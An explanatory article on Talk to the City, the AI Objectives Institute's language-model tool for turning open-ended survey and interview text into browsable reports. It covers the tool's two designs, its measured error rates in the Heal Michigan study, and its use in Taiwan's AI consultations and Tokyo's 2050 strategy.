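# Talk to the City: The AI Objectives Institute's Tool for Collective Deliberation

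## What the tool is and how it makes a report

Talk to the City is an open-source tool that turns large amounts of free text (survey answers, interviews, meeting transcripts) into a report that readers can browse. It uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pick out the separate points people made, sort them under headings and link each point to the words it came from. The AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research lab, has been developing the tool since February 2023, mainly for people who lead or govern groups, from small unions to government agencies.

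An opinion poll can reach thousands of people but asks them narrow, often slanted questions that somebody else wrote, while a focus group lets people speak in their own terms but has room for very few of them. In *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, Turan and McKenzie (2024) explain that human analysts can read only so much open-ended text, so large consultations give up detail. Both worked on the tool, and they expect a language model to do enough of the reading that organizers no longer have to choose between scale and depth. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes the same tension but is a little more guarded, calling AI "a partial but meaningful solution".

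### Origins and purpose

Peter Eckersley, an Australian computer scientist, co-founded the institute in 2021. He was known for his work on internet privacy and security, notably Let's Encrypt, a free service that helps websites encrypt their traffic. He died in September 2022, and his colleagues Deger Turan and Brittney Gallagher took over, according to *AI • Objectives • Institute*, a page of public notes by Yasukazu Nishio, a Japanese software researcher who has tested the tool. Another of Nishio's pages, *Talk to the City*, records a remark by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg that Eckersley conceived the tool while the two were discussing how to use AI to elicit preferences from large populations. This is one man's recollection, but it fits with an early institute project to survey the needs of city residents. The institute dates the present design from five months after Eckersley's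 death, so the design is his successors' work, though the idea may have been his.

Some of the money for Talk to the City came from people worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023), a grant record from October of that year, recommends $500,000 for Talk to the City and a second project called Moral Mirror. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), a structured description of the tool, connects it to AI risk by arguing that if tools for collective decisions improve as fast as AI does, groups can keep up with the harder questions that AI raises about its own use and control, "creating a virtuous circle of improving AI's impact on society". In a post on its research strategy, the AI Objectives Institute describes this kind of work as differential technological development, which means speeding up the helpful uses of a technology relative to the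 dangerous ones. The virtuous circle also depends on somebody with authority over AI reading the report and acting on it, which the software can't ensure.

### Polis and alignment assemblies

Some of the tool's first data came from Polis, an online system in which people write short statements and vote on one another's. Nishio (2024) explains in *2024-06-14 Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation* that an "agree" counts as +1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "don't know" as 0, so each participant's votes become a row of numbers. Software then groups people with similar rows and displays the statements on which the groups voted differently.

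Nishio's example is a Polis consultation on same-sex marriage. One statement held that marriage as social recognition and marriage as a matter of tax and social security raise separate issues. Overall, 74% agreed with it, including 86% of the cluster where most people opposed same-sex marriage and 69% of the cluster that favoured it. Polis could find this agreement because people on both sides had voted on the same statement. But voters get tired as statements accumulate, many of them nearly identical and some unclear. Votes also don't record people's reasons, which free text can include.

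An alignment assembly is a public consultation meant to shape how companies build AI or how governments regulate it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, promotes the format. An early report on generative AI made with the tool used data from such a consultation, which the Project ran in Taiwan in 2023 with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The institute's first product page, *Talk to the City*, shows the report.

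### The first design: a map of opinions

Two quite different programs have been called Talk to the City, and accounts of how it works often describe only one of them. According to the product page, the older program uses a language model to extract arguments, then groups similar ones and presents the result as a map that readers can explore. Nishio, who ran the code, describes the steps in more detail.

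First, the model (GPT-3.5 by default) turns each response into a list of short, readable statements, guided by a few worked examples in its instructions. The tool then converts each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that statements with similar meanings lie close together. According to Nishio, closeness is measured by cosine distance, which for two embeddings *u* and *v* is 1 − (*u*·*v*)/(‖*u*‖‖*v*‖). This is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

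The next step is grouping, which uses BERTopic, a ready-made procedure for finding topics in a collection of texts. BERTopic relies on UMAP and HDBSCAN. UMAP reduces the long lists of numbers to a few dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The UMAP documentation presents this as a help to clustering, and reducing to two dimensions also gives the coordinates for the map. HDBSCAN looks for clusters, which Nishio explains as dense regions separated by sparse ones. It doesn't need the number of clusters set beforehand, and it handles stray points well. The product page doesn't mention any of the three, so this technical account relies on people who worked with the code, whose descriptions agree. *Deep Cluster Extraction*, the notes to a companion script, also says the tool uses HDBSCAN.

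To label the clusters, the software looks for words that are frequent in one cluster and rare in the others (a standard weighting called TF-IDF, with each cluster treated as a single document). The language model then writes a commentary on each cluster. The reader sees a scatter plot in which each dot is a statement. A flat plot can't preserve all the distances among the long lists of numbers that represent the statements, so two neighboring dots may be less alike than they look.

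Nishio saw merit in this order of work. Jiro Kawakita, who devised a Japanese method of sorting notes by hand, complained that people tend to start with categories in mind and push the notes into them. He wanted them to compare the notes with one another and let the groups form. Clustering by machine does something close to that, although Nishio doubted that it could fully replace the manual method.

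McKenzie's talk *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* presents the tool as combining clustering with chatbots that help people discuss diverse viewpoints.

### The second design: topics first

The later program keeps the name and drops the map. When Nishio, in *prev Talk to the City Try*, tested it, the notes recorded that "the algorithm is completely different" and that there was no scatter plot to be found. Turan and McKenzie describe four steps, for which they used GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo:

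1. The model receives the full text of all the responses or transcripts and writes a two-level list of topics and subtopics.
2. With that list in hand, the model goes through each response, extracts the key claims, and files every claim, along with the passage it came from, under a topic and subtopic. A claim here is a short statement of something the person said.
3. The model compares the claims within each topic and subtopic and merges those with equivalent content, pooling the passages behind them. This is deduplication.
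4. The software sorts the topics by claim volume, draws charts and produces a web page.

Interviews on audio or video need a step before all this, in which speech-recognition software writes the transcript.

The language model now does what embeddings and clustering did before. The first step depends on how much text a model can take in at once, which was a constraint when the project began. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) found that such limits significantly affected the insight and quality of summaries. The institute credits editable instructions and GPT-4's larger capacity for the good organization of an early report.

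Putting the topics first makes a report easier to read, with ordered headings instead of the map's cloud of dots. It also brings back a version of Kawakita's worry, because the headings, though drawn from the participants' own words, are set before the model extracts any claims. If the first step misses a minor theme, claims about it have no natural place in the second, and the model may file them under a loosely related heading or skip them. The older program could form unexpected clusters from the statements themselves.

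### What goes in and what comes out

The basic input is a spreadsheet saved as a CSV file, with one response per row. The Process Card lists survey answers, multiple-choice results, Polis data, tweets and blog posts among other inputs the tool can process. In the copy of the code described in GainForest's *Talk to the City*, each row needs only an identifier and a comment. Optional columns hold the participant's name, a link to a video and a timestamp. With the link and timestamp, a reader can go from a claim in a report to the moment in an interview when the person said it.

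The report groups claims under topics and subtopics, with quotations under each claim, so a reader can start from a heading and go down to one person's words. It also shows how many respondents discussed each topic and subtopic. All the data is available in a separate file for other analyses.

The Process Card also lists suggested reasons for significant disagreements between groups of respondents, an output that the four steps leave out. The institute calls these reasons cruxes. When Turan introduced the tool to Taiwan's civic-technology community in late 2023, g0v's notes described it as a way for policymakers to find "specific cruxes of disagreement" and mentioned peace mediation and refugee camps as possible settings. Unlike a claim, which restates something a participant said and can be checked against the original passage, a crux is the model's conjecture about why two groups differ,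 and both groups might reject it.

Whoever commissions the report has a good deal of influence over it, because the user can edit the prompts, the written instructions that the model follows at each stage. The settings that the institute has found most useful are the number of clusters at each level, suggested themes for the top level, the length of the quotations and how aggressively the model merges similar claims. Suggesting themes is in tension with the tool's stated purpose. The Process Card recommends the tool for complex discussions in which leaders want to avoid imposing a frame through narrow questions, but a leader who supplies the themes imposes a frame after people have answered. There can be good reasons to supply them, such as matching the headings of last year's report, but a reader would need to see the prompts to know whether a leader had done so.

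The Process Card lists a usual cost in 2024 of under $10 for about 100 paragraph-long responses. At that rate, 5,000 responses would cost no more than about $500, far less than paying people to read them. GainForest reports that a run takes between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, depending on file size.

The institute assumes that the report's creator can survey a sufficiently representative part of the group, which the tool's low price does not guarantee. It asks readers to take the results as "accurate but not precise", since the model makes mistakes. Participants also cannot answer one another. The Process Card describes this as an intentional limit and says that automated analysis cannot replace discussion.

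### The hosted version

Making a report in 2024 could be difficult. The Process Card says that less technical users found it intimidating to upload a CSV file and edit a prompt. Nishio, a programmer, also had trouble with the newer program's interface. Settings ran off the edge of the screen, and the software required a key for an outside service that the task did not use.

By September 2025 the institute was presenting the tool as an online service. The introduction to its code, again titled *Talk to the City*, links to a live site where visitors can try the tool without installing anything, and includes technical instructions for developers. GainForest's copy, an example of such a browser version, has a form for the title, description and data file, optional advanced settings, and a page where signed-in users can find their past reports. Users of that copy supply their own key for a language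 model and so pay the model's provider directly. Anyone who sets up the copy must also make the folder that holds the reports publicly readable, which is a concern if the data includes confidential interviews.

Turan and McKenzie planned something more ambitious, an AI interviewer that would ask participants follow-up questions and point out aspects of an issue they had not mentioned. Those features were still in development in mid-2024. The institute remains active, and Reletter's directory entry *AOI’s Newsletter* lists an issue from February 2026.

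### What the order of topics means

The top item in the tool's ranked list is not necessarily the one that matters most to most people, although readers tend to assume it is. Suppose a union asks four members what should change at work. Respondent A makes three claims about scheduling: rosters come out too late, managers change shifts without notice, and weekend work always falls on the same people. Respondents B, C and D each say, in their own words, that pay is too low.

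| What one counts | Scheduling | Pay | Topic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims before merging | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Claims after merging | 3 | 1 | Scheduling first |
| People | 1 | 3 | Pay first |

Turan and McKenzie place the sorting after the merging, which on a plain reading gives the middle row, where one talkative member outranks three who agree. They do not say whether a merged claim counts once or once for every passage behind it. Scheduling leads under the first count and ties with pay under the second. The merging also depends on a setting. If the user asks for cautious merging, the model may leave the three pay complaints separate because their wording differs, and the tie returns even though the four members' comments have not changed.

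A topic's rank depends on its claim volume, which rises with the number of different things people say about it, so rank doesn't measure support. Agreement lowers claim volume because people who make the same point end up sharing one claim. A grievance with many parts will therefore tend to rank above a simple demand that everybody shares.

The number of people, which the report gives, is a better guide, but it counts those who raised a subject, not those who hold a given view of it. Respondent A never mentioned pay, so the union can't tell whether A also thinks it is too low or is content with it. On Polis, A could have voted on the pay statement. The institute's Process Card puts identity-validated voting and similar ways of adding up preferences outside the tool's scope. It says a report should give its creators a better basis for asking further, more specific questions.

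## What the makers' own case studies found

Topic headings and counts are useful only if the claims beneath them match what people said. When the AI Objectives Institute began testing the tool on real data, its first product page listed several open questions, including whether language models were "already reliable enough to prove helpful". The institute's most thorough attempt to answer this is a study in Michigan, where the people quoted in a report checked it themselves.

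### The Heal Michigan interviews

Silent Cry is a nonprofit that supports formerly incarcerated people and their families. Its director, Shawanna Vaughn, wanted to tell their stories in more depth than conventional reporting allows. She worked with the institute on Heal Michigan, a report that could go to activists, local lawmakers and possible allies. In the summer of 2023 the project recorded about eight hours of video interviews with 12 people. Ten of them had been in prison, many for more than ten years. The interviewer asked what challenges their community faced and what might solve them.

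According to Nishio's summary of the AI Objectives Institute's *Using AI to Give People a Voice*, the team interviewed people over Google Meet, cut filler words and the interviewer's remarks from the recordings, and made timestamped transcripts. Participants agreed to let the team publish their names and interviews online. After the team explained in non-technical terms what a language model is and that the text would go to OpenAI's servers, participants also agreed to the use of anonymized transcripts in such a model.

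GPT-4 Turbo extracted 529 claims, about 44 per person. Housing discrimination, digital literacy and access to jobs were common concerns. Many viewers told the makers that the video clips attached to the claims helped them understand the participants better than reading the same words in a transcript would have. One participant found it moving just to see his own interview in the report.

Turan and McKenzie report that the team asked every participant to review the claims drawn from their interview, because this was an early demonstration with members of a marginalized community. Participants could flag a claim as inaccurate if the model had summarized it badly, as miscategorized if it was right but under the wrong topic, or for removal. The team then either removed the claim or edited it and had it approved again.

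### What the participants flagged

The participants flagged 26 claims, or 4.91% of the total.

| Participant | Claims | For removal | Inaccurate | Misfiled | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 13.5% |
| 7 | 79 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10.1% |
| 4 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 76 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7.9% |
| 6 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 38 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.6% |
| The other six together | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
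| All twelve | 529 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 4.9% |

Turan and McKenzie call the 4.91% an error rate, but more than half of it consists of removals, a category that covered duplicates and "other removal requests". Someone who has second thoughts about a remark can ask the team to remove it even if the model summarized it accurately. Participant 3 has the highest rate in the table but marked no claims as inaccurate or misfiled. Those two categories together account for 11 claims, or 2.1%, and inaccurate claims alone for 1.3%. Duplicates are the tool's fault, since it is supposed to merge them, but the makers don't say how many of the 15 removals were duplicates. The share of claims in which participants found a real fault is therefore between 2.1% and 4.9%.

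The makers also give a "revised error rate" of 2.84%, which is the 15 removed claims divided by the original 529. This is not the share of mistakes left in the finished report. The team had corrected the other 11, so the finished report should have contained nothing that a participant still objected to.

The 26 flags were very unevenly spread. Six participants had none, whereas probably only one or two would have if the flags had fallen on claims at random. Participants 1 and 7, who had by far the most claims, had six of the seven claims flagged as inaccurate. Longer or more involved accounts may be harder to summarize, or these two may have read more strictly. A participant who skimmed the list would have a zero in the table, just like one whose claims were all correct.

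The makers found no hallucinated claims in this review. They advise users to look for conflation instead, because they saw the model combine separate but related points here and in transcripts from Taiwan. The absence of invented claims is reassuring, at least on this material. The seven claims that distorted what a participant said are still a concern, because a reader without the source passage would have taken them for that person's view.

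### What the review could not catch

One woman described leaving prison and being unable to find housing even though she had done all the right things. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the streets. She fixed it up over the years, and eventually the owner signed it over to her. The team made several versions of the report, but her story did not appear among the quotations about access to housing in any of them.

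Participants had no flag for points missing from the report. Their review measured precision, the share of the report's claims that are correct, but could not measure recall, the share of the points people made that appear in the report. To measure recall, someone would have had to list the points in the interviews independently and look for each one in the report, which would have taken a few days for eight hours of video.

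High precision can come at the expense of recall. In the makers' example of what goes wrong, the model reduces a personal experience to "there needs to be better access to housing". Nobody would flag that sentence as an error, so a report made entirely of such sentences could have an error rate close to zero.

Turan and McKenzie treat the lost story as a matter of interesting versus obvious content. They found the model better at finding broad themes than at picking out striking details, and they planned a collection of prompts to draw out the right kind of story for each project. I think they understate the loss.

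Her account is arguably more useful to a lawmaker writing housing policy than the general claim that housing is hard to get, because it also describes an empty building that somebody could repair and come to own.

The model's word choice was also a problem. In its Process Card, the AI Objectives Institute lists language that goes against a community's norms as an area for improvement, and gives "convict" as the example from this report. Participants also used terms that outsiders needed explained, such as "prison gerrymandering" (counting prisoners as residents of the district where the prison stands) and "good time credits" (time off a sentence for good conduct). The makers tried using several AI services to explain such terms, including GPT-4 with web search, but wanted them to be more reliable before adding their explanations to a report.

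### How far the 5% figure carries

The Process Card also gives a less favourable estimate for the tool's reports in general, that up to 10% of the extracted opinions were redundant with others in the same topic or didn't belong under their heading. The AI Objectives Institute says this made reports less readable and "occasionally misleading". In Michigan, at most 19 claims, or 3.6%, had faults of this kind, even if every removed claim was a duplicate. Both figures can be right, because "up to" suggests the worst reports rather than the typical one, and a participant who checks only their own claims won't notice that one of them repeats somebody else's. Leftover duplicates also add to a topic's claim volume, so at 10% they could easily reverse the order of two topics of similar size.

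In their general conclusions, Turan and McKenzie cite the 5% error rate as evidence that language models can summarize "large-scale or longform discussions" with reasonable accuracy. The study used only twelve interviews, which are longform but not large-scale. The developers also ran it on a report they had already revised, using GPT-4 models from 2023 and 2024. A newcomer's first report might well contain more errors, though a current model might make fewer.

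Developers train models on human ratings partly to make their output less offensive, and Turan and McKenzie worry that this could skew how a model represents opinions that are politically incorrect or widely considered immoral. Heal Michigan also did little to test this, because its participants asked for things like jobs and housing, and a model is unlikely to soften such requests.

### The Mina Foundation trial

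The makers' trial with the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, had the opposite problem of too little text. The foundation was building a decision process for a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a body whose members' votes are weighted by the number of digital tokens they own. Under the plan, any member could propose a change, and a randomly selected committee of experts would accept or revise it. All voting members would then vote and explain their choice through a bot on the chat platform Discord. A near-consensus either way would settle the proposal, while a mixed vote would send it back for one more round. Talk to the City would organize the explanations and display them beside the votes.

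The trial used governance suggestions from the foundation's board members. Fewer than half of Mina's members responded, and many who did voted without giving a reason. The report separated positive from negative reactions and set out six distinct areas of concern. But it had substantially fewer claims per subtopic than other reports with similar numbers of respondents, and its quotations were often too short to convey the reasoning behind a claim. Outsiders can't examine the report, because the foundation's discussions are confidential.

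Turan and McKenzie attribute the thin answers to weak incentives rather than to the model's analysis. They are right that the analysis wasn't at fault, since no model can summarize reasons that nobody gave. The Michigan participants knew that their report might influence policies that affected their daily lives, whereas Mina's members were filling in a form. As a remedy, the makers propose the AI interviewer they were developing. It might draw longer answers from members who take part, but it would do less about the majority who didn't respond. Such a report also has a mismatch, because the votes come from everyone who responded but the reasons come only from those who chose to write.

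The makers also argue for using the tool in a DAO because a language model has no stake in the outcome. A member appointed to analyze everyone's comments would gain unusual influence over the result, and an outside analyst might later join the organization. But whoever edits the prompts still has influence, so a DAO that wants to keep influence proportional to token holdings would need to agree on the prompts too.

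### The makers' advice

From these trials and their work in Taiwan, Turan and McKenzie conclude that the tool works best when readers want to find the overall themes in long or plentiful material, including themes the organizers didn't expect. They also recommend using it alongside a vote and analyzing the votes separately. They expect poorer results from sparse data, discussions full of jargon and projects that depend on particular anecdotes. Heal Michigan was an awkward fit on that last criterion because it set out to convey people's lived experience, though the video clips probably made up for some of what the claims left out.

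Much of the makers' practical advice involves more human work. They recommend that users generate a first set of topics, then amend the prompt to merge or rename any that overlap. They also recommend that people who know the subject add background for outsiders. For consultations that cover several complex topics, they suggest separate rounds, because a wide range of ideas makes it hard to keep a report both short and clear.

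They also suggest asking participants to confirm the summaries of their views, as in Michigan. This is probably the most valuable check, since it corrected or removed every fault the participants noticed. It need not become more burdensome as a consultation grows, because each person reads only their own claims. However, organizers have to be able to contact participants again, which rules out most anonymous surveys.

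### A later trial by outsiders

The case studies don't show how much the language model adds over cheaper methods. In May 2024 the AI Objectives Institute was studying this by comparing the tool's output with that of older techniques such as topic modeling and clustering.

*Testing Deliberative Technologies to Identify Optimal Use* (Smith, 2025) describes a looser comparison with other deliberation tools, made outside the institute. Common Good AI, an American nonprofit, tried four tools with 25 student volunteers between May and July 2025. For Talk to the City, the students chatted on WhatsApp with a bot that asked how and why they used AI for their assignments and followed up on their answers. The tool then grouped their responses.

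Students found the bot easy to use but too agreeable, and wanted it to challenge them. It also kept asking questions, so they couldn't tell when the conversation was over. Because they didn't see one another's ideas while taking part, they felt they were putting their own into a "black box". The Michigan participants, who could look up their own claims and watch themselves on video, had a very different experience of the same tool, so people's experience depends a good deal on what organizers show them and when.

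Smith thought the tool grouped and represented the students' opinions better than the others did, including CrowdSmart, the main tool Common Good AI uses. This opinion deserves some weight because it favors an alternative to the organization's own product. But Smith says the program was not a rigorous evaluation, and it produced no error rates. The group was also smaller than the 50 or more people many of these tools are designed for.

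## How governments and campaigns have used it

In Taiwan and Japan, governments, a broadcaster and a candidate for governor have used Talk to the City with far larger groups than the 25 students in Common Good AI's trial. They were consulting the public rather than testing the software, and they published little about errors compared with turnout.

### Taiwan's consultations on AI

Taiwan's government has traditionally consulted citizens through public hearings and "listening sessions". Turan and McKenzie write that hearings are easier to join but tend to have little effect on policy, while listening sessions are open only to invited citizens and stakeholders. In May 2023 the Ministry of Digital Affairs tried a different approach by joining the Collective Intelligence Project's programme of alignment assemblies. The ministry's *Alignment Assemblies* describes the goal as a public consensus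 on the needs and risks of AI.

The first consultation was about generative AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists copyright, compensation, bias and public services among the consultation's subjects. According to Tang, the Ministry of Digital Affairs spent a month asking people online how they felt about the technology, then invited those who had raised very good points to spend a day together in Taipei or Tainan. The ministry dates these workshops to 26 August and 2 September 2023. It also hosts an interactive Talk to the City report on the online part of the consultation.

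The Ministry of Digital Affairs said it would use the two discussions to adjust a language model. Tang later said the government had tuned its own model, TAIDE, to participants' wishes using constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. People in Taipei and Tainan expected very different things of AI. If the tuning worked, ordinary people's views changed how an AI system behaves, which is close to what the AI Objectives Institute hopes for. It is hard to tell how much Talk to the City contributed, because TAIDE's developers could have learned those wishes directly from the meetings.

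A larger series, the AI Assembly, followed in late 2023 under the Taiwan AI Academy. More than 400 people attended five workshops on language models, medical data, data sharing, Web3 (online services built on blockchains) and education. Organizers interviewed experts to decide on the questions and gave participants reading material in advance. The Web3 workshop used a "fishbowl", in which audience members can choose during the discussion to join a small panel of speakers.

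The workshops produced over 2,000 opinions. The team transcribed the discussions, summarized them with GPT-4, sorted the opinions under five questions and had GPT-4 classify them into finer categories. It then used Talk to the City, alongside Polis and a manual review. Turan and McKenzie don't make clear whether the tool worked from the full transcripts or from the summaries. If it used the summaries, it was condensing text that GPT-4 had already condensed.

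The report had a main heading for each workshop's subject, plus others such as "Society and Culture" and "Individuals and Society" for concerns that came up in several workshops. Turan and McKenzie consider these additional headings a benefit, since they expect a human analyst might have relied on the workshops' subjects for structure. They may be right, but headings this broad would suit almost any discussion of AI, and an analyst looking for shared concerns would probably have found them too.

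The report was also too long to skim. The makers had allowed up to ten subtopics per topic, and the model used all ten. Under "Future Prospects and Challenges", for instance, it listed "Workshop and Discussion" (what taking part might lead to) separately from "Workshop Experience" (how taking part felt).

Allowing fewer headings shortens a report but pushes the model to merge ideas that don't belong together. One version of the report included the claim "Technological advancements may reduce the number of times caregivers visit the hospital." Two of the remarks filed under it were questions. One speaker had asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for patients, and the other whether technology would mean fewer people accompanying patients. The model combined these questions into a prediction about how often caregivers visit, which neither speaker had asked about. The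 difference matters to a hospital planner because fewer patient trips would free up appointments, whereas fewer companions would mostly free up relatives' time.

The makers kept the long version because its readers didn't need a brief one. Staff from the ministry and the institute then interviewed several people who had used other deliberation tools. The interviewees agreed that this report conveyed context and nuance better. Turan and McKenzie conclude that the tool "ensured that a broader spectrum of voices was heard", but they don't name a policy that changed.

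They also mention a report on same-sex marriage and two on the platforms of leading presidential candidates. For the election reports, the tool organized what politicians had said in past interviews, so these weren't consultations.

### Recursive Public

The institute also took part in Recursive Public, an international project that asked people what AI policy should deal with first. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) lists the other partners as Chatham House, a British think tank, and vTaiwan, a volunteer community that runs consultations on Taiwanese policy. OpenAI funded the project as one of ten under its Democratic Inputs to AI grant.

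The project had 528 people in an open international group, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan, for a total of 1,067. Devine and colleagues also report that "700+" people took part in the online consultations, so perhaps not everyone who joined voted or wrote. mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024) says that one consultation asked what should be "top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys artificial intelligence".

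The international group answered on Polis, but the question was too broad to divide voters into distinct camps, so the usual map of people was not very informative. The team used the older version of Talk to the City, which maps ideas. To narrow 389 statements to 250, the team kept only those that had more than five votes and on which over 75% of voters had answered the same way. The tool arranged these in nine clusters.

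Participants generally agreed on digital rights, on AI and power, and on AI's environmental footprint. The team found geopolitics, international governance, and democratisation and security "notably more divisive", but the 75% rule had already removed the most contested statements, so the remaining difference was between broad and very broad agreement. Some of the agreement was in rejecting ideas, such as a world government that would supervise AI.

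The model's labels needed revision. It proposed "AI and Environmental Sustainability" for one cluster and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation" for another. After comparing the wording in each cluster, the analysts renamed them "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism". An analyst also wrote the description of every cluster, and Devine and colleagues acknowledge that others might legitimately have interpreted the map differently.

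Talk to the City was not used after the agenda was set. For a follow-up discussion on whether AI should adapt to local laws and cultures, the team had Anthropic's model Claude summarize the youth group's statements, alongside human analysts. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, by the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), nonetheless describes that discussion as using the same process.

International participants came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the UK, about 65% were men and 52% worked in or around AI. The team had recruited through its own contacts, social media and newsletters, including that of Effective Altruism London. Devine and colleagues defend this approach by citing vTaiwan's principle of involving the affected parties instead of drawing a representative sample. The principle suited vTaiwan's consultation on Uber, where the affected parties were obvious (drivers, riders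 and officials), but it's harder to apply to AI in general, which affects nearly everyone.

The team sent its results to OpenAI, but Devine and colleagues concede that the pilot lacked the "robust decision-making end point" that Taiwan's parliament has usually given vTaiwan.

### From a Tokyo election to television

In Japan the tool spread through Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. In *Late May 2024, a turbulent time*, Nishio recalls introducing Anno to Haruyuki Seki that month. Seki brought up Talk to the City in the chat that followed. Nishio already knew of the tool but had not tried it because it looked like too much trouble.

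Nishio soon tried it on public comments about AI and copyright that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs had collected, and mapped 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people. When a government publishes the comments it receives, anyone can make a second summary this way and compare it with the official one. The makers' case studies don't cover this use.

On 12 June, Anno's campaign published a report on reactions to his candidacy, and three days later it published another on issues before the Tokyo assembly, according to Nishio's *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality*. In its slogan, the campaign promised updates based on everyone's opinions. Nishio's *anno2024* lists the reports alongside a manifesto that reached version 1.1 and a public code repository for the election, but it doesn't tie any revision to a particular report. Anno lost to the incumbent, Yuriko Koike.

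That October, Nippon TV worked with Anno on its coverage of the lower-house election. Nishio (2024) reports that the broadcaster's *news zero* programme used the tool to map over 38,000 election posts from X. The posts were unsolicited, and one user could have written dozens of them. Nishio hoped the map would break filter bubbles, in which people see only opinions like their own. It could show other opinions to viewers who follow one political side on X, but it left out voters who don't post there.

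According to a summary that Claude drafted for Nishio, 60,000 posts were collected in 25 minutes on election night, and the results were on air 85 minutes later. An AI-written draft is a weak source for these figures, but they are plausible for software that can send many requests to a model at once. The project also produced an improved version of the tool that worked on phones and wrote more accurate comments on each cluster.

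### Tokyo's 2050 strategy

Koike's government then adopted the method. Anno became an adviser to GovTech Tokyo, which the city set up in 2023 to develop its digital services, and helped it gather opinions for a long-term strategy.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government asked people what they wanted Tokyo to be like in the 2050s, according to the governor's press slides, *未来の東京へのアイデア 募集状況* (2024). People could answer by online form, email or post, or on X with a hashtag. Between 22 November and 12 December 2024, they sent 11,388 ideas. A child under ten wanted shoes that float in the air, and a man in his fifties wanted the golden age of Japanese companies back. The city extended the deadline to 20 December and received 27,915 opinions in total.

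The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's official analysis, *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について*, says that "AI" grouped, summarized and visualized these opinions but doesn't name the software. The government's *Tokyo Showcases Its Approach to OSS at UN Open Source Week 2026* (2026) names Talk to the City. Nishio's *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening* (2025) does too, adds that the city also used other methods, and links to GovTech Tokyo's copy of the code. At an interim stage, the software had extracted 12,102 points from 11,622 opinions, or about one each, so each opinion gave Tokyo much less material than a Michigan interview did.

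The city published the analysis on 31 January 2025 and used it to redraw the policy fields of its previous strategy.

| Field in the old strategy | Fields in the 2050 draft |
|---|---|
| Children's smiles | Children; child-rearing |
| Growth and learning | Education; youth (new) |
| Safety and security | Urban resilience; disaster preparedness; neighbourhood safety; medical care |
| Urban functions | Town planning and housing; infrastructure and transport |
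| Culture and entertainment | Culture and entertainment; tourism |
| Business and innovation | International finance; industry |

Nishio explains that tourism became its own field because so many comments filed near culture were about attracting visitors or about poor infrastructure. In *デジタル民主主義に関する取組紹介*, slides for a national government panel, Anno credits the exercise with revealing that support for young people was a neglected issue. The exercise also showed officials that residents who say "safety" may mean disasters or crime.

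This is the clearest case of the tool's output changing an official document. But the Tokyo Metropolitan Government also considered which areas it thought the administration should strengthen, and adding a heading doesn't commit it to spending any money. It lists related parts of the draft strategy beside each summary of opinions, so readers can see where an opinion fits, but they can't tell whether officials would have written the same plan without it.

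According to notes in the official analysis, "residents" means everyone who sent an opinion, wherever they live, and the city set aside matters outside its powers, such as the electoral and tax systems. Worries about higher taxes do still appear in a summary on the cost of living. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government later told a United Nations event that it had gathered feedback from "approximately 27,000 residents", but that figure counts opinions, not people, and some of the senders may have lived outside Tokyo.

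### Kouchou AI and mass submissions

In March 2025 Anno's team released Kouchou AI, whose name joins the Japanese words for "broad" and "listen". Nishio (2025) describes it in *public information AI* as partly based on Talk to the City and adapted to how Japanese local governments and politicians work. Staff who don't program can make a report by uploading a spreadsheet. Readers can open a large cluster to see the smaller ones inside it, and the software can pick out clusters of especially similar opinions.

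At its release the team was still planning a defence against what the translated announcement calls a "majority attack", in which a group sends so many submissions that its view appears dominant. A map of embeddings is highly vulnerable to this because identical messages have identical embeddings. A thousand copies of one text would form the densest possible cluster, and software that looks for dense clusters would find it first. Talk to the City's later design offers some protection, because deduplication should merge the copies into one claim, but the count of people behind that claim would still be inflated.

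One summary in the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's analysis describes a waterfront entertainment district with luxury hotels, superyachts, Formula E races, jobs for women and older people, and hydrogen energy. Many people are unlikely to have come up with that combination independently. One enthusiast may have written at length, or a group may have shared a text, but the summary has no count to help readers tell which. Nearly 60% of all the opinions arrived in the last eight days of the collection period, a surge that could be due to the governor's press conference on 13 December or to an organized campaign.

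A defence has to avoid discounting real agreement. When a union urges its members to write in, they may send similar messages because they sincerely agree. Anno suggests linking such tools to My Number, Japan's national identity system, so that each person could vote only once. That would stop one person from posing as many, but it would also discourage people who will speak only anonymously, and it would not stop large groups of real people from sending the same paragraph.

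### Turnout, speed and influence

Anno says that Tokyo's new process brought in 100 times as many comments. When the city later asked for comments on the finished draft in the ordinary way, it received 261 submissions containing 582 separate points, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *意見募集結果* (2025). The 27,915 opinions from the new process are 107 times the number of submissions and 48 times the number of points.

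Most of that difference probably comes from what people were asked to do rather than from the software. It takes a minute to post a wish for the 2050s on X and much longer to comment on a government draft. The tool made it practical to invite so many answers. An advantage of the smaller consultation was that the city published a reply to each comment it listed. Somebody who wrote only "I want to get married" learned which part of the strategy deals with helping people who hope to marry. Many replies ended with the same sentence about keeping the opinion for future reference, but the earlier contributors received only a summary of everyone's answers.

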